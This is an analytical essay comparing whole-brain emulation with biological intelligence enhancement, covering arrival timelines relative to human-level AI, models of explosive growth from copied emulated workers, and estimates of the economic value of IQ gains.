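The memo estimates a total of about six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. The six-month figure is hard to believe, because a one-year scan alone would exceed it and a three-month scan would need about 64,000 microscopes, which somebody would have to build first. Checking the result would also take time. The memo estimates that an emulation could run at most about five times faster than a person, so comparing a year of its behaviour with a year of the original's would take at least ten weeks.

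Schons is more doubtful about how much AI could help, and notes in Asimov Press that many steps have to happen in sequence and that specialists need years of practice at the bench. Experiments might also show that a scan has to record hundreds of different molecules instead of a few, and every extra round of staining and imaging would add work.

But emulation could take much longer than the memo estimates and still arrive before an enhanced child grew up. If the estimate were too short by a factor of ten, the first emulation would run about ten years after human-level AI, when a child conceived on the day the AI arrived would still be in primary school. AI could also speed up the stem-cell biology, perhaps by as much as it speeds up neuroscience, but it would not shorten childhood. So human-level AI reverses Benson-Tilsen's order for any purpose that needs a grown person, provided somebody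 still wants an emulation enough to pay for one.

### Two timelines

The two timelines below use assumed dates to illustrate how the order changes. Both concern strong enhancement, since clinics already sell the weak kind.

In the early-AI timeline, human-level AI arrives in 2030 and the first human emulation runs in 2032. AI also solves the remaining problems with germline methods within a year, which is a generous assumption, and the first strongly enhanced child is born in 2032.

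In the delayed-AI timeline, a ban or a long stall postpones human-level AI until 2100. The germline method works in 2040, and the first child is born in 2041. Emulation arrives in 2068, which is Schons's optimistic date plus the smallest delay Schons considers likely. The first reasonably priced emulation that can learn a job follows in 2075.

| Meaning of "first" | AI arrives in 2030 | No AI until 2100 |
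|---|---|---|
| Somebody demonstrates it | Emulation, 2032. The child is born the same year but can't show exceptional ability until about 2042. | Enhancement. The child is born in 2041 and tests well by about 2051. Emulation follows in 2068. |
| It is worth its cost as work | Emulation in the 2030s, if anyone has a use for one. Enhanced workers start in 2052. | Enhancement, 2061. Emulation follows in 2075. |
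| It shows in national statistics | Emulation could by the early 2040s. Enhancement can't before 2052. | Too close to call. |

The early-AI result for national statistics depends on chips. If each emulation needs 20,000 chips, 1% of the stock that the memo projects for the end of 2027 could run 50 emulations. The memo projects that the stock will more than double each year until then. If it doubled every year afterwards, 1% of it could run more than a million emulations by 2042, when the oldest enhanced child would be ten. But with AI available, it's possible that nobody would use chips this way, and then neither route might ever show up in the statistics.

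With AI delayed, the third row is close because enhanced people enter the workforce slowly. Suppose a tenth of all parents used the method from 2041, far more than use IVF now. By 2081 the enhanced workers would be 20 to 40 years old and make up 4% to 5% of a workforce aged 20 to 65. If factories could make the hardware, emulations that became affordable in 2075 could overtake them within a few years, because each copy would start out trained.

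The other rows depend on when emulation arrives. If Schons's optimistic date of about 2048 were right, and the emulation could learn, it would be working thirteen years before the first enhanced adults. If emulation were delayed until 2098, enhancement would come first in all three senses.

A ban on human-level AI would also affect the two routes differently from a stall. Governments would have to decide whether an emulation counted as human-level AI, and limits on large computers would make emulations harder to run. If Byrnes is right, emulation research would also produce the knowledge the ban was meant to suppress. Germline research would raise none of these problems. Under a stall, neuroscientists could still use the AI tools they already have for tracing neurons.

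### What a fast adult method would change

A treatment for adults would remove the twenty-year wait. Suppose that, in the early-AI timeline, AI designed a treatment during 2030 and each trial took a year. If the first trial succeeded, the treatment would be ready in 2031 or 2032, at the same time as emulation. If success took three or four trials, it would be ready in about 2034. Biological enhancement would then come a couple of years after emulation instead of twenty, and would come first if the emulation project ran late. Treated adults could also return to jobs they already knew, and unlike emulations, they would not each need 20,000 chips.

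If AI is delayed, a method of enhancing adults has until 2061 to arrive before the first enhanced children start work. Benson-Tilsen expects the obstacles to such methods to require decades of research, but two or three decades from 2026 would end between 2046 and 2056. The *FAQ* suggests that each tenfold increase in the number of connections in a brain implant might take several years. Getting from under 10,000 to over a million takes at least two such increases, so even at ten years each, engineers could reach a million by about 2046. They would still have to find out whether a million connections made anyone more intelligent.

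So by Benson-Tilsen's own estimates, adult methods could put enhanced people to work sooner than germline methods. The stronger reason to prefer germline methods is that they are more likely to succeed, because nobody yet has a treatment for adults that we have good reason to expect to work. If somebody found one before 2068, biological enhancement would still come before emulation in the delayed-AI timeline, even if germline methods failed.

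### Which timeline is more likely?

Benson-Tilsen sees no good case for being more than 80% sure that AI smarter than people will arrive within 15 years, and gives three reasons:

- AI needs far more examples than a person to learn something, and is worse at coming up with good new concepts.
- Most of its abilities come from imitating human work, so rapid progress doesn't show that it can think for itself.
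- AI speeds up programming, but programming isn't what holds back the most important research.

Some of the evidence from 2026 supports these doubts. Wiblin notes that the evaluation group METR's tests of task length cover well-specified software problems whose answers a computer can check. By July the best models could often complete tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. But among tasks of the length that AI completes half the time, it completes about a third every time, a third sometimes and a third never. The people it is measured against were also new to the software, and someone who knew it well might have finished some tasks in a tenth of the time. AI systems put in charge of a real shop and a café still struggled with the less clearly defined parts of running a business.

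The doubt about new concepts has held up less well. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which is hard to describe as imitation. The AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code and contributes heavily to its own improvement. AI still needs huge numbers of examples, and some of its trouble with untidy work remains.

Even if AI does need another breakthrough, it might not take long. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes this point by listing the discoveries behind today's language models. The entries from 1967 onwards are dated 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, so the gaps shrink from 43 years to 2. The trend looks steeper than it is because the recent entries are smaller advances than the early ones, but the list gives no reason to expect another 43-year wait.

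A commenter on the *FAQ* describes an intermediate possibility in which, by about 2031, models might be able to set their own training tasks and so build their successors without people. Each new skill would still require a new model, so progress would be slow for a computer and might continue that way for years before it sped up. Benson-Tilsen finds parts of this plausible but expects plateaus. This scenario makes little difference to the order of arrival, because several years is still much less time than a child takes to grow up.

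The *FAQ* also illustrates its case with constant yearly chances of AI arriving, 5% in one example and 10% in another. At 5%, the chance that human-level AI has still not arrived after 35 years, when the first enhanced workers start their jobs in 2061, is 0.95³⁵, or about 17%. At 10% it is 2.5%. Benson-Tilsen calls the 10% rate extremely aggressive, but after the events of 2026 the 5% rate looks low.

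Those odds are enough for Benson-Tilsen's purpose, which is to reduce the risk of extinction, because even a small reduction would be worth a great deal. But a chance of at most one in six means the early-AI order is much more likely, unless governments agree to stop AI and keep it stopped for a generation.

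## What would emulated workers do to an economy if nothing cheaper could do their work?

Hanson's predictions of falling wages and very fast growth hold only if emulations can learn ordinary jobs and no purpose-built AI can do those jobs for less. The second condition matters because no employer would pay an emulation more than the price of a machine that did the same work. If both conditions are met, emulations would end the shortage of skilled workers that limits every economy today. Hanson estimates in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and that much of the rest reflects labour costs indirectly.

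### Copying a trained worker

Most of the cost of emulated workers is in making an emulation and training it for a job. After that, each copy costs only the hardware to run it. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that one scan is enough for any number of copies. Hanson guesses in IEEE Spectrum that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. An employer could also train several emulations and copy only the best.

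In the 1994 essay, Hanson uses an emulated contract lawyer to explain who would pay for the copies. An investor offers to lend a copy of her the price of its hardware. The copy would start work immediately and repay the loan from its wages. If she has no strong feelings about being copied, she will agree as long as she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on the wages left over. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers their pay, but she keeps agreeing until pay reaches the lowest income she would accept for a copy. If even a few lawyers think this way, pay across the profession falls to about the lowest that any of them will take. There are then more lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of her, and most of the other lawyers have lost their jobs.

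The same process would spread to trades in which no emulation was trained, since a copy could borrow enough money to learn the job. It would happen more slowly in physical work, and Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. A large family of copies might also think too much alike to do creative work well.

### How fast could the copies multiply?

Let K be the price of one emulation's hardware and y its yearly earnings after running costs. If N emulations spend all their net earnings on hardware for new copies, they can buy N × y / K copies in a year. Their number therefore grows at a rate of y / K, which gives:

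doubling time = ln 2 × K / y

The term ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If the hardware for one emulation costs $10,000 and an emulation earns $100,000 a year, the number of emulations doubles about every 25 days. This assumes that factories can deliver the hardware at once, and that the hardware has become far cheaper than the 20,000 chips per emulation in the 2026 memo.

Earnings would not stay at $100,000 for long. Economists often describe output with an equation such as:

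output = A × L^0.7 × C^0.3

L is the number of workers, C is the stock of buildings, machines and other capital, and A is the level of technology. The wage is what one more worker adds to output. If C stays the same, each tenfold increase in the workforce halves the wage, because more workers share the same equipment. Suppose an emulation at first earns $105,000 and costs $5,000 a year to run:

| Workforce compared with the start | Wage | Net earnings (y) | Doubling time |
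|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $105,000 | $100,000 | 25 days |
| 10 times | $52,600 | $47,600 | 53 days |
| 1,000 times | $13,200 | $8,200 | 10 months |
| 10,000 times | $6,600 | $1,600 | 4 years |

When the workforce is about 25,000 times its original size, the wage only covers the cost of running an emulated worker, so nobody has a reason to pay for another copy.

Investors could slow the fall in wages by building more equipment for the copies to use. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, model an economy that invests in both digital workers and other capital. They had AI in mind, but the mathematics is the same for emulations. With no improvement in technology and no fall in hardware prices, they find that output grows by more than 30% a year if:

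cost per worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here s is the share of output that people invest instead of consuming. If they invest 20%, a digital worker can cost up to about $15,000. At $10,000 per worker, the same model gives growth of about 40% a year, so output doubles in a little under two years. Even if people invested everything, output would take about four months to double. The 25-day figure therefore applies only to the first copies, while they are still too few to affect wages.

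### Hanson's growth model

Hanson announced a fuller model on a mailing list in September 1998 as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, and later revised it as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The model covers any machine that can replace a worker, including an emulation.

In this model, doing one job well makes the other jobs more valuable. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs that suit them best. Cheaper computers then raise human wages, because people do the remaining jobs and those jobs become more valuable. But as prices fall, computers take over more of the work. Once they can do nearly all of it, cheaper computers lower wages, because an employer can always buy a machine instead of hiring a person. The wage then equals the yearly cost of owning the machine:

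wage = machine's price × (interest rate + rate at which the price is falling)

The fall in price counts as a cost because the owner could have waited and paid less. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35% a year. If a machine costs $10,000 and the interest rate is 20%, the wage is about $5,500. Two years later it is about $2,750.

The model's growth rate is:

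growth = (a + α·n + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

General technology improves at rate a (1% a year), the human population grows at rate n (1.5%), and computer prices fall at rate p (35%). The other three numbers measure how strongly output depends on human labour (α = 0.25), ordinary capital (β = 0.5) and computers (γ = 0.02). With these values, the economy grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. When machines can replace workers, labour's 0.25 is added to γ, raising it to 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles about every 18 months.

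Hanson calls the estimate conservative, mainly because technology in the model doesn't improve faster when the economy grows faster. In a variation where technology improves with experience, replacing less than 4% of human labour's contribution cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Such a large effect from such a small change suggests that the exact numbers are unreliable.

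Other assumptions make growth too fast. Machines in the model appear instantly and never wear out, and computers keep getting cheaper at the same rate. The fall in computer prices matters most. If it stopped, the equation would give growth of only about 4.3% a year, even with machines doing all the work. Erdil and Besiroglu don't need falling prices to get fast growth because they assume that doubling all workers and capital doubles output, while Hanson assumes that it less than doubles output.

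The wage prediction is less robust than the growth prediction. Some people may always want a living person to serve or entertain them. If such jobs keep α at 0.05, the economy still doubles every 27 months, but human wages rise along with output instead of collapsing.

### Extrapolating from past eras

Hanson has a separate argument for fast growth that doesn't depend on computers or copying. In IEEE Spectrum he divides economic history into three eras. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years, and the industrial economy every 15. Growth therefore sped up about 250 times with farming and 60 times with industry. If a new era brings a similar jump, Hanson expects the economy to double every week to every month. His own figures imply slower growth, with the economy doubling every three weeks or so (15 years divided by 250) to every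 three months (15 years divided by 60).

Earlier versions gave other ranges. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) suggested a doubling time of between one month and four years. Later that year, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. In its 2000 revision, a simple sum of four growth curves implied a next doubling time of between 18 days and four years, while a model that let one era blend gradually into the next implied 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

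Hanson preferred the blended model, although it did worse in his own test. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that the world economy would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, and the economy actually grew 37-fold. In the December 2000 revision, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new era with a doubling time of days. The date of the next jump is even less certain. Predictions range from 1963 to 2162 depending on the method, and three of the predicted dates had passed before the revision appeared.

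The growth model explains how emulations would speed up growth and gives a doubling time of 18 months. The extrapolation gives a doubling time of weeks but doesn't explain how an economy could grow that fast. If the economy grew by 45% a year after emulations arrived, the model would be right and the extrapolation wrong.

Two jumps are also very little evidence about the size of a third, and the data behind them is poor. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a 2020 review of premodern growth data, traces a standard set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an old book. Hanson's world output figures appear to rely on the same estimates.

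David Roodman, who has built a rival model in which growth accelerates continuously, points out in a comment on the review that Hanson doesn't specify how far the data should scatter around his curves, so nobody can properly test how well they fit. Roodman adds that if each era brings a similar jump, another could come within days of the next one and make the economy double every few seconds. But he doesn't think slow growth is a safer prediction, because his own model also leads to explosive growth.

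Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages, which calls into question whether steady doubling is the right pattern even within an era. This doesn't directly refute Hanson, because his eras concern total output, which also depends on the number of workers. But it is another reason to doubt that we can use history to predict how large the next jump would be.

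### Copies who have ideas

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* predicts that the economy would double every year or month if a machine could instantly copy people. Karnofsky puts more weight than Hanson on the copies' ideas. In this account, for most of history, ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth kept speeding up. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* dates the end of this cycle to about 1880, when families began having fewer children as they grew richer. Copying would restart it, because people could again turn output directly into more people.

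In Karnofsky's example, 100 people produce 100 units of goods. Every ten units pay for one copy of a person, and the group's ideas raise productivity by 5%. The next year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in total, which pays for at least 11 more copies. A larger population has more ideas, so growth accelerates until resources run out. In Hanson's basic model, by contrast, technology improves at the same rate however many workers there are.

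Whether growth would accelerate depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Using estimates for the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate if doubling all the workers and equipment raised output by at least 60%. An increase that large seems plausible unless land or some other fixed resource runs short. Karnofsky's historical argument is weaker because it relies on the same doubtful premodern data as Hanson's. Karnofsky acknowledges that the data are disputed.

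Copies of one person might also keep having the same ideas. Karnofsky replies that the copies could specialise. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna, for instance, could work in physics, chemistry and computer science.

In a sequel, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, Karnofsky argues that people running on computers could do more than ordinary people who had been copied. They could run much faster, or make hundreds of temporary copies to try different solutions to a problem and keep the most successful. Karnofsky thinks their lack of bodies would matter little, because they could design chips and direct robots to mine the materials and build the computers. This would also require robots good enough to do that work.

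Karnofsky also worries more than Hanson about who controls the computers. If digital people had no legal rights, anyone who owned a server could copy them and force them to work.

### What could hold growth back?

In a 2016 Econlib assessment of Hanson's book, the economist Bryan Caplan predicts that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month. He expects political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks to prevent it, and says Hanson has nowhere near enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. In the comments, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks which bottleneck could not be doubled within a year with any amount of technology. Another reader argues that emulations need only hardware, electricity and connected buildings, all of which could plausibly double monthly.

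Caplan doesn't name a specific bottleneck, but Hanson (1998) had already listed several in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*. He argued that one new technology rarely speeds up a whole economy, because production also needs land, energy, specialised workers, places to put waste and approval from regulators. Even if electricity cost almost nothing to generate, consumers would still pay most of their bill, which covers delivery. Emulations would be an unusually strong exception because they could supply nearly every kind of specialised worker, but they could not make more land, and regulators might take as long as ever to approve a factory.

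Aghion and Jones suggest that whatever is essential but hard to improve may limit growth. A formula from Erdil and Besiroglu shows how much this could matter. If a tenth of all tasks still need living people, digital workers do unlimited amounts of everything else, and one kind of task can partly replace another, output rises 100-fold. If a quarter of tasks need living people and tasks are harder to substitute for one another, output rises only eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the second set of assumptions unfavourable but don't rule it out.

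Energy and land set looser limits. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight delivers about 1,000 times as much energy to the Earth as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least 100-fold even if producers never used energy or land more efficiently. Growing 100-fold would take about ten years at Hanson's 18 months per doubling, or less than seven months at one doubling a month. Growth would then have to slow unless producers became more efficient or moved into space.

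Building the equipment may be harder than finding the energy. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy grew by about 10% a year while catching up with richer countries, with a peak of about 15%. They argue that 30% would be only twice that peak, and that digital workers could help with the building. Hanson's 45% would be three times the peak. No economy has come close to doubling in a month, so Caplan's doubts about growth that fast are well founded. They are less convincing for growth of tens of per cent a year, which needs only cheap copies and a few years of heavy investment.

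### Who would gain?

Faster growth would not necessarily make living people richer. If the number of emulations doubled along with everything they used, output would double while living people consumed no more than before. Hanson denied in 1998 that his model predicted poverty for all, saying its results were consistent with humans getting either all the consumption or no more per head than the machines.

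Owners of capital would gain the most. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expects land and businesses that build or supply the machines to gain value about as fast as the economy grows. At 45% a year, $10,000 in a broad investment fund would become about $900,000 in ten years if the owner spent none of it. People with no savings would have only their wages, which could fall below what a person needs to live. In the 1994 essay, Hanson therefore advises people to save more and spread their investments, and suggests new financial products for selling a share of their future wages.

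The first people to become emulations would gain in a different way. They would have the most experience and a proven record, so investors might prefer to copy them instead of paying to scan someone new. Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost every kind of job. Most of the copies would be poor, with wages just enough to pay for a tiny body, a little space, a few watts of power and a network connection. Hanson sees this as their choice, much as parents accept the sacrifices of having children. But investors would choose which minds to copy, and favour people willing to accept such a life.

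In 2006, Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes argued by email about the distribution of wealth. Hughes had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". He thought most people had little reason to trust they would end up better off, and he wanted a basic income, limits on copying, and laws that gave emulations some of their computing time for themselves. Hanson replied that he was making a forecast, not recommending that governments do nothing. His 1994 essay had already suggested taxing emulations to compensate people who lost out.

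Hanson also asked Hughes who would count as poor. A tax on emulations that paid for human incomes would take money from billions of very poor copies and give it to much richer humans. Hughes wanted to redistribute from rich to poor, whether human or emulated, but admitted he didn't know whether to treat a million copies as one rich person or a million poor ones. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise emulations' wages more than tenfold, perhaps from $1 to $10 a year, because employers would have too much to gain by evading it.

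They agreed that large wage increases would stop most copies from being made. Hanson considers this a serious drawback because he thinks it is good to create people whose lives are worth living. Hughes thinks only people who already exist have rights, so limiting copies wrongs nobody.

Hughes is right that Hanson's advice to invest would do little for the billions of people who have almost nothing to invest. But growth would make it cheap to support them. After ten years at 45% a year, compounded continuously, the economy would be about 90 times as large, and a tax of just over 1% of output would raise as much as the whole economy had produced at the start. This would help only if governments were able to collect the tax and willing to share the revenue.

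Caplan doubts that living people would keep that power if emulations were psychologically like humans. Living people would own most of the wealth but contribute nothing to production, and emulations would vastly outnumber them. Emulations could also go through many generations during one human generation, so even a small risk of conflict in each would add up. If they ran 1,000 times faster than people, 1,000 of their generations would pass in 25 years, and a 0.1% risk in each would make the chance of at least one conflict about 63%.

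Hanson answers such fears in the 1994 essay by arguing that short people don't band together to kill tall people, because the two groups live and work together and neither would be safe afterwards. He would let emulations live, work and trade alongside everyone else, and warns against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. The comparison is weaker in the economy he predicts, because hardly any living people would have jobs and emulations might run too fast to talk with them.

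## What would more intelligent people do to an economy?

Emulation would add workers to an economy, while biological enhancement would make some existing workers more capable. More intelligent people could raise output by doing their own jobs better, making other people more productive, or producing more and better research. Economists can estimate the first effect from wages. The other two could be larger but are much harder to measure.

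### What an IQ point adds to earnings

*Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* (Grosse and Zhou, 2021) reviews studies from rich countries that tested people when they were young and recorded their later earnings. The estimates range from 0.5% to 2.5% higher earnings per IQ point.

The review's preferred estimate is 1.4% higher lifetime earnings per point, based on an American survey that followed people from age 20 to 50. Analysts compared earnings with scores on a military aptitude test, adjusting for family background, self-esteem, childhood sociability and people's sense of control over their lives. Each point was associated with 1.3% higher earnings at age 30, 1.8% at 40 and 2.2% at 50. The lifetime figure is near the bottom of that range because ability affects earnings less in people's early twenties, and because economists give less weight to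 money that arrives later. In 2016 dollars, an extra point at birth is worth $10,600 to $13,100 in lifetime earnings.

In a Swedish cohort, each additional IQ point was associated with about 1.3% higher earnings between the ages of 20 and 65. Among men who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957, the figure at age 35 was 0.58% after adjustment for family background. An older American estimate of 2.37% is probably too high because it was not adjusted for family background. A round figure of 1% is therefore slightly cautious. There is less evidence for poorer countries. For India, Lutter, Colson and Cooke combined wage data with experts' judgements of how much an extra point would raise income.

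A correlation between scores and pay doesn't show what would happen if somebody raised a person's score. Attentive and persistent people may do better both in tests and at work. Ability also leads people to stay in education, which in turn improves their scores. Random errors in the tests have the opposite effect and make ability look less important than it is. Grosse and Zhou report that the economist James Heckman and two colleagues corrected for the effect of schooling on scores and for random test errors, and found that the link with hourly wages weakened only modestly.

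Public health measures come closer to an experiment, because they change children's brains without changing their families. An earlier study by Grosse and others estimated that the fall in American children's lead exposure raised their IQs by 2.2 to 4.7 points, adding $110 billion or more to the lifetime earnings of each year's four million births. But the study calculated the earnings by multiplying the IQ gain by the wage premium from other studies, so the result doesn't independently test that premium. A British evaluation of iodine supplements for pregnant women used the same method, with a premium of 1% per IQ point, and concluded that the supplements might pay for themselves. Even a direct comparison of earnings before and after the fall in lead would be hard to interpret, because lead also harms attention.

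#### Evidence from genes

Lombardi, Jandarova and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Genetic Propensity for Education on Labor Market and Health Trajectories*, followed the incomes of 51,056 Finns for up to 25 years after they finished their education. They compared people at the 90th and 10th percentiles of a polygenic score for education. Both groups started on similar pay, but after 25 years the high scorers earned €7,534 more a year, and over the whole period they earned about 13% more.

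For 12,871 of these people, the team also had the parents' DNA. Holding the parents' scores constant, to isolate the effect of the genes the child inherited, reduced the gap in lifetime income by 71%. The father's score predicted more of the child's income than the child's own score did. Embryo selection can change only the genes the child inherits. If the same reduction applied to the whole sample, about 4 of the 13 percentage points would remain, and choosing the best of ten embryos by this score would raise expected lifetime income by less than 2%.

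The result suggests that studies of unrelated people can greatly overstate the effect of changing genes alone. It doesn't refute the 1.4% estimate, because the score predicts education rather than IQ.

The Finnish results also give a reason to doubt that the country as a whole always gains when a worker earns more. High-scoring graduates came to earn more than others largely by moving to firms that pay all their staff more. If the number of jobs at such firms is limited, some of these graduates took jobs that others would have had, and their higher pay is partly a transfer from those people. Higher scorers with only a secondary education earned no more than others with the same level of education.

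### Do other people gain as well?

Capable people can also contribute more than their pay reflects. Someone might teach colleagues a better method, prevent mistakes that others would have had to fix, or run a household well, without earning more for it. Grosse and Zhou note that counting housework and volunteering raises the average American's lifetime production by 57%. If ability helps as much with unpaid work as with paid work, an IQ point is worth $16,800 to $20,400.

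Some economists think the benefits to other people are far larger. Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* that a nation's average test score matters much more to its prosperity than a person's score matters to theirs. The usual evidence is a regression, a statistical comparison of average IQ and income across countries. One such regression associated each extra point of average IQ with $229 more output per person, and each extra point among the top 5% of a country's people with $468 more. If higher IQ caused those differences, a national enhancement programme would be worth much more than individual wages suggest.

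#### The dispute over national IQ

Many of these comparisons depend on a database that the psychologists Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen first published in 2002. Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* describes the main objection, that the samples don't represent the countries. For some countries, they contain too many children or people from rural areas. In 2010, critics tried to reproduce the low estimates for African countries and couldn't. They found Lynn's methods for choosing data unsystematic and too vague to repeat. One of them, the statistician Jelte Wicherts, says later versions of the database have many of the same flaws.

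The psychologist Rebecca Sear has listed 174 studies that use the database and has written to 18 journals about them. By November 2025 her efforts had led to two retractions, and the publisher Elsevier was finishing a review of the papers in its journals.

Better samples would not show whether low test scores cause low income or low income causes low scores. Poor countries have more disease, worse nutrition and less schooling, all of which can lower scores. One of the two retracted papers made a version of this argument. It found that infectious disease was the best predictor of a country's average IQ, according to Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* (2024). That finding is unreliable because the data behind it were, but Grosse and Zhou cite separate studies from low- and middle-income countries in which childhood vaccination was associated with higher cognitive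 scores and more schooling.

Wealth also affects how much talented people achieve. Agarwal and Gaule's *Invisible Geniuses* (2020) compared entrants to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for teenagers. Those from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than equally high-scoring entrants from rich countries. A regression across countries would wrongly attribute some of that difference to intelligence.

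International school tests have better samples than the IQ database, but richer countries also have better schools and healthier children, so the direction of causation would still be unclear. These objections don't apply to the wage studies within countries, which don't use the database. Benefits to other people may be substantial, but cross-country regressions can't measure them. It is safer to start from the wage premium and treat any wider benefits as an uncertain addition.

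### If a tenth of each generation gained 15 points

Suppose that, from some year on, a tenth of all newborns gain 15 IQ points, and that they come evenly from the whole population. Each point makes a worker 1% more productive. People start work at about 20 and stop 40 years later, and every year's births are equally numerous. Once the whole workforce has turned over:

gain in labour productivity = 0.10 × 15 × 1% = 1.5%

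Productivity is unaffected for the first 20 years, then rises by a little under 0.04 percentage points a year. It is 0.75% higher after 40 years and 1.5% higher after 60. An economy that grows by 2% a year gains 1.5% in nine months.

At 1.4% per point, the final gain is 2.1%, and the full range of wage estimates gives a gain of 0.75% to 3.75%. The calculation also assumes that investors provide more equipment to match the more capable workforce. If they didn't, the gain would be about 1% instead of 1.5%, based on the output equation used earlier for emulated workers.

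Both the size of the gain and the number of children are beyond what clinics can now achieve. Even choosing among 200 embryos would add only about 11.5 points, by the estimate in *How to Make Superbabies*. Assisted reproduction accounts for 6–7% of births in Israel and Denmark, according to Willy and Faria (2025), in *Techno-natalism*, and IVF for less than half that share in the United States. The table shows how the result changes with the number of users and the size of the gain, again with 1% per point and a full turnover of the workforce:

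| Share of births | Gain per child | Labour productivity | People above 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No change | 0.135% |
| 3% | 4 points | +0.12% | 0.14% |
| 7% | 6 points | +0.4% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 15 points | +1.5% | 0.35% |
| 3% | 30 points | +0.9% | 0.61% |
| 90% | 15 points | +13.5% | 2.1% |

The rows for 3% and 7% of births with gains of 4 and 6 points show roughly what present methods could do in the United States and Denmark. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calls the consequences of such selection "more or less trivial", and the table supports that view.

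Shulman and Bostrom forecast that embryo selection would have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. This fits the example in which a tenth of births gain 15 IQ points, where productivity would be only 1.1% higher by then. They also thought that large effects could build up if several generations used selection, and that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large changes much sooner.

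Branwen thinks that such eggs could add 15 to 30 IQ points, and that the children of today's IVF users alone would then dominate the next generation's elite positions. The arithmetic supports this only at the top of that range. If 3% of children gained 30 points, they would make up nearly four-fifths of everyone above 145, but only about a third if they gained 15.

### How much depends on the most able?

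In the example with a tenth of births, the enhanced group averages 115, and 2.28% of its members score above 145. The share in the whole population therefore becomes:

0.9 × 0.135% + 0.1 × 2.28% = 0.35%

That is 2.6 times the original share, and the increase is greater for rarer levels of ability. About five times as many people would score above 160 and twelve times as many above 175, if the bell curve still holds that far out. In a population of a billion, the number above 175 would rise from about 290 to 3,400.

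These people hardly affect the 1.5%, because there are few of them and the wage premium gives each the same percentage gain as everyone else. Nearly all of the gain comes from ordinary workers doing their jobs somewhat better.

The upper tail would matter as much as the average only if very able people created large benefits that don't show up in their pay. The additional people with IQs above 145 make up about 0.21% of the workforce, so to raise output by another 1.5%, each would need to produce benefits for others equal to the output of about seven average workers. Few managers or lawyers are likely to do that, but a scientist whose discovery is useful everywhere could do far more.

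#### Ability and discovery

The Olympiad is good evidence that differences in ability still matter at the top, because everyone who competes is already exceptional at mathematics. Marginal Revolution's *The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (2018) reports that Agarwal and Gaule followed the careers of thousands of teenagers who had entered between 1981 and 2000. With each extra point they scored, participants were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, have their work heavily cited, and win a Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours. Success in the contest might itself have helped by giving participants confidence or a place at a better university, but Agarwal and Gaule could not test this directly.

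PsyBlog's *Top Earners Have Lower IQs Than Those Earning Less* describes a study in which the link between ability and pay levelled off about one standard deviation above the average, and the highest-paid 1% were slightly less intelligent than the people just below them in pay. This needn't conflict with the Olympiad results, since mathematicians receive very little of the money that others eventually make from their theorems. Shulman and Bostrom likewise argue that earnings leave out much of the value of innovation.

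But not every additional person with an IQ above 145 would become a scientist. Shulman and Bostrom cite a group with ability at the one-in-10,000 level, of whom 7.5% held tenured academic posts, though some of the others probably did research in companies.

#### What more research would add

Economists often model the growth of technology with an equation such as:

growth rate of technology = c × R / A^β

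R is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If effort rises permanently, technology grows faster for a while. The easier ideas then run out sooner, and growth returns to its earlier rate, with technology at a higher level than it would otherwise have been. When β is 3, that level rises with the cube root of effort, so doubling the number of researchers eventually makes technology 26% better.

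The result for the worked example depends on how much of the world's research comes from people above 145:

- If they do all the research that matters, 2.6 times as many of them would make technology about 37% better in the end.
- If they do a tenth of it, total effort would rise by 16% and technology would improve by about 5%.
- If they do a hundredth, the improvement would be about 0.5%.

Even the middle case is more than three times the gain from wages, so much of the economic argument for enhancement depends on a share that nobody has measured well. The gain would also take a long time to arrive. If technology normally improves by 1% a year, about half the gain would come in the first two decades after all the additional researchers were at work.

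The gain also depends on the number of research jobs. If universities and companies hired no more people than before, each enhanced researcher would replace someone a little less able, and the economy would gain only the difference between them. That gain could still be valuable. One calculation on the blog Astral Codex Ten treats a 1% improvement in the thinking of ten million scientists as equal to hiring another 100,000. In the model above, that would make technology about 0.3% better.

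#### People more able than anyone so far

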